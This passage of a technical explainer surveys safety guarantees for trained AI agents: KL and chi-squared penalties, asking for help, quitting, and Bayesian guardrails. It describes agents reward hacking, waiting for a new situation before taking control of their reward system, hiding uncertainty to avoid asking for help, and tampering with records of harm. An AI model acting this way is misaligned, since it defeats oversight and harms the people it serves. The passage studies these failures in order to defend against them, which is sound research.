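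Suppose the chi-squared divergence is 1 and the proxy reward rises by 0.8 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.40 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound allows it to fall by up to 0.13. A developer who knows the correlation r can train the policy to maximize the right side of the bound, because that side depends on the policy. A positive value guarantees that the true reward improves.

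Comparing occupancy measures matters for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty that compares only actions can give a lower bound on the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, a penalty on actions is equivalent to one on occupancy measures.

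They tested several penalties in five environments. The table gives the true reward (higher is better). The last column uses the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
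| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in every environment. The chi-squared penalty beat the base policy in all five environments. It also beat the KL penalty on actions in all five, though the difference in RLHF was small. However, the results in the table are for the best of several penalty strengths for each method, judged by the true reward. Developers who have only a proxy could not choose the strength this way. The chi-squared penalty did perform well over a wider range of strengths.

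The experiments also depart from the theorem by estimating the divergence, because occupancy measures are too complicated to compare exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and calculated the estimate from its output. An error in this network can make the penalty too small, in which case the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

Developers also have to know r, which is hard to estimate when catastrophes are rare. Suppose the true reward equals the proxy reward, except that a catastrophe occurs once in a million steps and subtracts 1,000 standard deviations of the proxy. The true correlation is then 0.71. But a sample of 100,000 steps has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case the measured correlation is 1 and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

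### When the base policy only predicts a trusted one

All these limits rely on the base policy being safe. In practice, the base policy is often a model trained to predict what people would do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model does not keep an advanced agent close to the people the model imitates.

Training the base policy to predict the trusted people makes KL(trusted||base) small, and the penalty on the new policy makes KL(new||base) small. The developers want KL(new||trusted) to be small, but the first two being small does not guarantee this. Suppose the trusted people never delete a live database, while the base policy and the new policy both do so once in a thousand tasks. Then KL(trusted||base) is 0.001 nats and KL(new||base) is zero, but KL(new||trusted) is infinite.

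In a situation unlike any in its data, even a good predictor cannot rule out actions that the people would never take, so it gives those actions some probability. The new policy can then raise the probability of whichever of them earn the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Their proof has three steps:

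- Take any hypothesis about how people behave and any event E that has not yet happened. Another hypothesis says that people behave in the same way until E happens and then switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
- The second hypothesis needs a program only slightly longer than the first, by Δ bits. These bits describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy.
- Before E happens, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no data can favour the first. Together, the switching hypotheses therefore keep at least a share 2^−Δ of the predictor's total weight.

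An agent that waits for E and then pursues maximum reward diverges from the predictor by at most Δ bits, or 0.69 × Δ nats. If Δ is 100 bits, the divergence is at most 69 nats over the agent's whole life, which averages to 0.00007 nats per action if the agent takes a million actions.

The limit does not depend on how safely the trusted people behaved. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

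The theorem is about reward, and the claim that near-maximum reward leads to catastrophe needs a separate argument. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure the highest reward permanently only by taking control of the system that rewards it, and that is capable enough to recognise this. If safe behaviour also earned nearly the maximum, the theorem would be much less worrying. The ideal predictor also cannot be computed, so real networks can only resemble it.

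The paper tests whether the argument applies to real networks by fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning, using Mixtral-8x7B as the base policy. The base model did not readily rule out simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this. The paper describes the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledges that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The experiment supports the claim about predictors but does not test whether policies with nearly maximum reward are simple.

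Limiting a different distance instead of KL would not necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues argue that total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) works much worse, even when the base policy imitates people perfectly. A limit of 1% on that distance lets any action's probability rise by one percentage point, no matter how rare the action was before.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base policy instead, so that it imitates people only where it is confident about what they would do and asks for help elsewhere. This removes the doubtful actions that the new policy could amplify, but the ideal version is again impossible to compute, and they had no way to test it.

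### KL penalties in reasoning models

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base policy. Since then, developers have increasingly trained reasoning models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

The KL penalty remains the standard starting point in the research literature. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same penalised objective for rewards from human preferences and for checkable rewards. It also notes that many practical algorithms optimise approximations of this objective. Theorems about the exact optimum, including the cap of exp(1/β), may therefore not describe the policies that training produces.

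A theory paper's use of the objective doesn't show that AI companies use it, and some published methods omit the penalty. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty because a reasoning model is expected to move far from its starting point. Limiting the size of each update can still keep training stable, but without the penalty the policy can move any distance from the base policy over many updates.

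<!-- Note to editor: the Lang/Fluri result (error-regret mismatch) is left out. The researcher's note marks its only source "check before use", because the tool refused the paper's own page as "not to be used", and nothing supplied here clears it. The sentence on DAPO rests on general knowledge, not on the supplied pages, and needs a source. -->

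## Can a guarantee do without the deployment distribution?

KL bounds and similar bounds compare the deployment distribution with the training distribution, so developers must know something about deployment in advance. Researchers have tried to avoid this requirement by letting a model keep learning after release, having it hold back on unfamiliar inputs, or training it towards a target defined for every possible input.

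### Learning after release

Online learning is the study of algorithms that repeatedly make a prediction, see the outcome and adjust. Many of its guarantees hold for any sequence of tasks, even one an adversary picks.

The halving algorithm is a simple case. Suppose the coding assistant starts with N candidate rules for deciding whether a deletion is safe, one of which is always right. On each request, it follows the majority of the rules that have not yet made a mistake. When the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules drop out, so

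number of mistakes ≤ log₂ N.

With a million candidate rules, the assistant makes at most 19 mistakes, however many requests it handles and whoever sends them.

If no rule is perfect, the assistant can pick a rule at random for each task, favouring those that have done well so far. When every loss lies between 0 and 1, a standard version of this method guarantees that over T tasks

expected total loss ≤ total loss of the best rule + √(T × ln N / 2).

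Regret is the excess over the best rule. For a million rules and a million tasks, it is at most 2,628, or 0.26% per task. Over 100 million tasks, the per-task bound falls to 0.026%. The method needs feedback after every task on how each rule would have done, so someone must judge even the deletions that the assistant declined.

These guarantees limit the number of errors or their total size, but not which errors occur. Nineteen mistakes would be an excellent result for a spam filter but a terrible one for an assistant with access to live databases. The regret bound also grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If the worst mistake is 10,000 times as bad as an ordinary one, the bound allows a loss equivalent to 26 ordinary mistakes per task.

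Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. Most online algorithms essentially try every behaviour and see what works. In the standard model, actions have no permanent effect on the environment. Online reinforcement learning allows lasting effects but usually assumes that the agent can recover from them.

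Plaut uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to illustrate why some assumption is necessary. An agent chooses once between two actions. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every later step, and the other to Hell, where it is always 0. The agent can't tell which is which. If it picks the left-hand action with probability a, it loses (1 − a) × T on average over T steps if that action leads to Heaven, and a × T if it leads to Hell. These losses add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more, and no algorithm can keep the average loss per step small in both cases.

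The agent could avoid the gamble if it could ask someone. In the halving example, the assistant makes no mistakes if it asks a person whenever the remaining rules disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so the assistant asks at most N − 1 questions. With a million rules, it might have to ask 999,999 questions to avoid the at most 19 mistakes it would make by halving without asking.

### Declining tasks with a high density ratio

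The assistant could also decline tasks that are much more likely in deployment than in training. Suppose a system predicts a distribution for the next task, and let r(x) be the density ratio of that prediction to P. The assistant accepts task x with probability

a(x) = min(1, d / r(x))

and otherwise hands it to a person. The developers choose the number d. If the prediction is right, then

probability of harm = average under P of r(x) × a(x) × h(x) ≤ d × p,

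because r(x) × a(x) never exceeds d. This is the quantilizer's cap on the density ratio, applied to inputs instead of actions. When the cost of a failure has no maximum, no more permissive rule gives the same guarantee, since all the cost in training might come from a single type of task.

In the earlier shift, Fortran grows from one task in 100,000 to 5%, a density ratio of 5,000. With d = 10, the assistant accepts only 0.2% of Fortran tasks and declines about 5% of all tasks. Its harm rate is at most one in 100,000, compared with a ceiling of 0.5% if it accepted everything. A task in a language that P never produces has an infinite ratio, so the assistant always declines it.

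The best d depends on how bad it is to decline a task. Because Fortran made up one in 100,000 training tasks, a tenth of the Fortran tasks could be harmful without pushing p above one in a million. Declining Fortran tasks is therefore the cautious choice if declining a task is less than a tenth as bad as a harmful action.

This method still uses a deployment distribution, but only as a forecast of the next task rather than one made before training. If the forecast misses the growth in Fortran tasks, the assistant accepts all of them and the harm rate can reach 0.5%. The forecast also has to ignore irrelevant differences, such as dates. Every deployment task is dated later than every training task, so a system that used dates would decline everything. The argument assumes that accepting one task does not affect which tasks come next.

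### Asking when plausible models disagree

Michael Cohen's LessWrong post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents an alternative in which an agent learns to imitate a human demonstrator in an environment that never resets. The agent keeps a Bayesian posterior over models of the demonstrator, underestimates the probability of every action, and, with the leftover probability, asks the demonstrator to act.

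One way to get such underestimates is to take the lowest probability that any plausible model gives. Suppose three plausible models give these probabilities when a customer wants old tables cleared out:

| | Archive the tables | Delete the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 2% |
| Model B | 95% | 5% |
| Model C | 10% | 90% |
| Lowest | 10% | 2% |

The agent archives with probability 10%, deletes with probability 2% and asks with probability 88%. If later evidence rules out model C, the chance of asking falls to 3%.

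A simplified argument shows why this limits harm. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the agent never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Let s be the probability of asking at some step. An action can happen because the agent takes it or because the demonstrator takes it when asked, so its total probability is at most 1 + s times the demonstrator's. Multiplying over all steps gives

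probability of an event under the agent ≤ e^S × its probability under the demonstrator,

where S is a limit on the sum of the asking probabilities along any possible history. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator and S = 5, its chance under the agent is at most 0.015%. The ceiling reaches 100% at S = 13.8, the same number at which the KL bound becomes vacuous.

No distribution of future situations appears in this argument. The main result announced in the post has the same form. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability under the agent is bounded, even if the agent starts out knowing nothing. The agent's questions also rapidly become less frequent. The theorem assumes that the true model of the demonstrator has positive prior probability. Cohen argues that this assumption is reasonable because the imitator can be larger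 than the person it imitates.

The number of questions could still be enormous. A commenter imagines N equally likely models, only one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model differs from the rest. The agent sees the same split of one model against N − 1 on every decision, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows like the inverse of the correct model's prior probability, which the commenter guesses is below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

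Cohen replies that the dependence is "certainly no better than that" and that the paper's bound is worse. The post invites help in tightening the bounds. But he finds the commenter's scenario implausible, because at least half of the models that start out more probable than the correct one should get each early observation wrong. If each observation halved the number of these competing models, about 10¹⁴ observations would be enough. The remaining models could predict correctly and would err only on purpose, so the number of further questions would depend on how probable such treacherous models are compared with the correct one.

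Another commenter sketches an algorithm that uses this ratio. It assumes that the correct model has a prior probability of at least δ, that malign models have a total prior probability of at most ε, and that people behave deterministically. The agent picks between two actions by adding up the prior probability of the surviving models behind each. It acts if one side leads by more than ε, or if the other side has no support, and otherwise asks. This takes roughly

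log(1/ε) + ε/δ

questions. With ε at one in a thousand and δ at one in a million, that is about a thousand. The first commenter accepts the argument for deterministic people but thinks ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The same commenter notes that training a neural network is more like finding one good model than comparing many, so running all the plausible models could multiply the cost of each prediction by a similar ratio.

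### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut's research agenda uses distance from past experience, instead of disagreement between models, to decide when an agent should ask for help. It assumes "local generalization", meaning that what an agent learned in one state also applies in similar states, but less reliably as they become less similar. The agent mostly follows a standard online learning algorithm. When the current state is too far from everything it has seen, it asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action.

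Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. Plaut and coauthors prove that, under local generalization and standard assumptions about how complex the mentor's behaviour can be, some algorithm achieves

regret / T → 0 and (number of questions) / T → 0

as the number of steps T grows. The agent ends up performing almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The result holds even if some actions are irreversible and the agent can never start again.

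Small regret makes an early catastrophe unlikely, because a catastrophe loses all the reward that would have followed. Suppose the regret over T steps is √T, the mentor earns a reward of 1 per step, and the agent runs for a million steps. Then the probability of a mistake at the start that reduces all later reward to zero is at most 0.1%. But the same mistake a thousand steps before the end loses only 1,000 in reward, so the regret bound could hold even if that mistake were certain. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so the mentor's own mistakes do not count as regret.

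How often the agent asks depends on how many dissimilar states exist. If states lie on a line of length 1 and the agent asks whenever no earlier state is within 0.1, it asks at most 10 times. If each state has ten such coordinates and the agent asks unless some earlier state is within 0.1 on all ten, the limit is 10 billion.

The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. A suitable measure would place requests about a test database far from requests about a live one. For X-rays, it might need to separate a 3 mm spot from a 3.1 mm one if the cancer risk jumped between those sizes. Plaut does not intend the algorithm for practical use and sees the theorem as a guide for designing systems that ask for help.

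Experiments show that the unfamiliar situations that matter can be hard to detect. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, and the agent collects it about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin to a random place, the agent often runs past it to the right wall. It has learned to reach the wall instead of the coin, an example of goal misgeneralisation.

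Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor to take over for the rest of a level. They compared methods for deciding when to ask by measuring the reward earned at each frequency of asking. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability, and in the other, it asked at random with a fixed probability at each step. More elaborate detectors, including one based on an ensemble of networks, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

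The random method worked well partly because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. An agent that has been playing for a long time has probably missed the coin, so asking late is useful. If reaching the wall killed the agent, it would often die before asking. The ensemble result is also discouraging for methods that rely on disagreement, because networks trained on the same levels may all learn to run right, in which case their outputs won't differ.

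Plaut's results for language models are more encouraging. Tests of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions compared the probability a model gave its answer with how often such answers were correct. Chat models' probabilities were inaccurate, but answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be correct, and this pattern was stronger in more capable models. A developer could therefore have a model ask for help when its confidence is low, though multiple-choice questions are far simpler than an agent's tasks.

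### When nobody can help

An agent without a mentor might still be able to stop. Plaut and colleagues studied 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools, and added instructions about quitting to each model's prompt. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Added instruction | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| You may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
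| You must quit in specified risky situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Safety rose by 0.64 on average for the proprietary models with the detailed instruction. This is a large gain for a few sentences of text, but the study did not include a prompt that encouraged safety without mentioning quitting, so the improvement might come from the reminder to be careful rather than the option to quit.

Liaw and Plaut prove a guarantee for an agent that can stop but cannot ask for help. At each step, the agent either follows its trained policy or takes a safe action with a reward of 0. Following the policy earns a positive reward in fully familiar states but may earn a very negative one elsewhere. The reward can change only gradually with distance from familiar states, which limits how much the agent can lose by exploring cautiously. For example, if the policy earns at least 1 in the most familiar state and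 its reward changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, following it at a distance of 3 loses at most 5.

The algorithm divides the states into small regions and tries the policy only in regions close enough to familiar states. It stops using the policy in a region once it has enough evidence that the reward there is negative. Regret per step, measured against the best possible choice between acting and stopping, again tends to zero.

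The theorem assumes that states are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The developers do not need to know this distribution in advance, but an attacker who adapts to the agent would violate the assumption. The agent also learns by making some harmful mistakes, which is acceptable only if the harm is limited.

Stopping isn't always safe. A coding assistant that quits halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and a car on a motorway can't safely do nothing. If every action might be irreparable and no one knows which is safe, the agent faces the Heaven or Hell problem again, and no algorithm can guarantee a good outcome. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* asks what would happen if many safe systems stopped to wait for instructions at the same time.

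Plaut argues that developers should not deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but expects them to face commercial pressure to do so. A misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty to avoid asking for help, so Plaut proposes asking for help as part of training an agent to be aligned, not as a way to catch one that is already misaligned.

### Taking the worst plausible prediction

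*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate guardrail that checks an agent's actions against many theories of how the world works. Each theory predicts the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability is too high under a sufficiently plausible theory.

The posterior probability of a theory is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the observations so far. If observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one. From then on, the guardrail can choose the theory with the highest value of

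posterior probability × predicted probability of harm.

This theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. Its posterior probability is no higher than the true theory's, so if it predicted less harm, its product would be smaller than the true theory's. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

Deployment data rarely come from a fixed distribution, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound without that assumption. It relies on the fact that evidence seldom counts heavily against the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, however long the system runs.

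The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory that has at least a share α of the combined posterior probability of itself and all the theories above it. If α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted by any theory kept.

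The guardrail always keeps the true theory because that theory's posterior probability stays above α and the combined probability in the comparison is at most 1.

For the request to clear out old tables, suppose the evidence gives a 99.9% probability that the database is a test copy and 0.1% that it is live. The average predicted chance of harm from deleting the tables is then 0.1%. With α = 0.0005, the guardrail keeps the theory that the database is live, so the ceiling on the chance of harm is 100% and it blocks the deletion. With α = 0.01, it drops that theory and allows the deletion.

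The guarantee does not use KL(Q||P), but it requires the true theory to be on the list, to describe deployment as well as training, and to start with a reasonable prior probability. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a 99% guarantee requires α below about 10⁻³⁰³. A guardrail that cautious would keep almost any theory the data had not ruled out, including strange ones that predict disaster from harmless actions.

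An experiment shows this trade-off on a small scale. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and harm occurred if a reward exceeded a set threshold. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of the rewards, so α had to be below about 0.00005 for a 95% guarantee. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything and the agent earned little. Harm was frequent when α was close to 1, because the guardrail blocked little. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

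The theorem guarantees nothing in this experiment once α exceeds 1/1,024. The ceiling held much more often than the theorem required, but this was misleading. At large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of harm, and most of the ceilings that held were for safer actions.

A limit on each action's risk also allows harm to accumulate over many actions. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many harmful outcomes when its limit was a 10% risk per action. Over 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 93%.

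Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the posterior for realistic systems and how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly. Errors in a learned approximation would be especially dangerous if the agent found actions that the guardrail wrongly classified as safe. The agent might also tamper with the records of harm. While those records are accurate, a theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm make the same predictions, so data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the theory of actual harm.

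### Training towards a defined posterior

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian posterior as the training target. Let B(y|x) be the posterior probability that statement y is true in context x. A prior and a fixed dataset determine this probability even for questions that never came up in training, although computing it exactly is usually impossible. A network called the Predictor learns to approximate B, and its loss is zero only if it matches B on every question.

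This changes what it means to generalise correctly. In the earlier coffee robot example, the training data did not determine whether breaking a vase was good or bad, but the posterior still gives a definite probability, such as 50%, that breaking it is harmful. Bengio and colleagues say that this turns generalisation from training to deployment into an optimisation problem. More computation brings the Predictor closer to B, which itself changes with more data.

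The proposal has several parts intended to keep the Predictor honest:

- Its training data distinguish direct observations from claims. If a ticket describes a database as a test copy, the data record that the ticket made this claim, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true.
- Training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. It can learn to predict those consequences, but developers cannot select a version because its answers led to outcomes they liked. In this sense, the Predictor is "disinterested".
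- A guardrail asks the Predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it does not occur. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

The main safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an allowed amount, as judged by the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. Then

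chance of producing a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The proof just averages over the bands.

This has the same form as the bound q ≤ M × p, with Predictors in place of tasks. R is the rate of danger before training, and C limits how many times higher that rate can be after training. The theorem therefore doesn't require a distance between training and deployment tasks, but it does require R and C, which nobody can directly compute.

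Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

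How convincing the example is depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. One mistaken belief, such as that gradual manipulation is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million had that belief, R would be at least one in a million. Such a belief would have to survive training, but anyone arguing that it is rare has to consider simple shared causes as well as the number of errors.

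The case for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if dangerous behaviour correlated with some feature that lowers the loss. Testers could show that a claimed value of R is too low by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band. Finding none would not prove that R is small, for the same reason that clean tests cannot prove a very low failure rate.

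Even a very small C × R would leave many failures uncovered. The theorem does not cover an isolated honest mistake, such as deleting a live database, or misuse, malicious prompts, agents built around the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. Bengio and colleagues also do not show that the posterior itself recognises the relevant dangers, which depends on the data. They assume that the true model of the world has positive prior probability and that the causal mechanisms of the future already operated in the past.

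They also have to assume that the guardrail would be safe over a whole deployment if the Predictor matched B perfectly. Suppose each answer can raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1. If the effects of 100 answers add up, the odds can rise by a factor of about 22,000, turning a one-in-a-million chance of harm into 2.2%. A system would need a budget for the total increase, and the paper leaves its design to future work.

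The proposal is mostly theoretical so far. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting data into observations and claims should achieve, but they do not provide a finished algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that the network might contain knowledge it cannot express in its answers.

Their argument that the Predictor will be accurate still relies on the deployment distribution. They assume that, with enough training, the share of deployment questions on which the Predictor differs noticeably from B tends to zero. That share depends on what users ask, but developers can measure the loss only on training questions, so the earlier difficulty with rare failures under a shift also applies to the Predictor.
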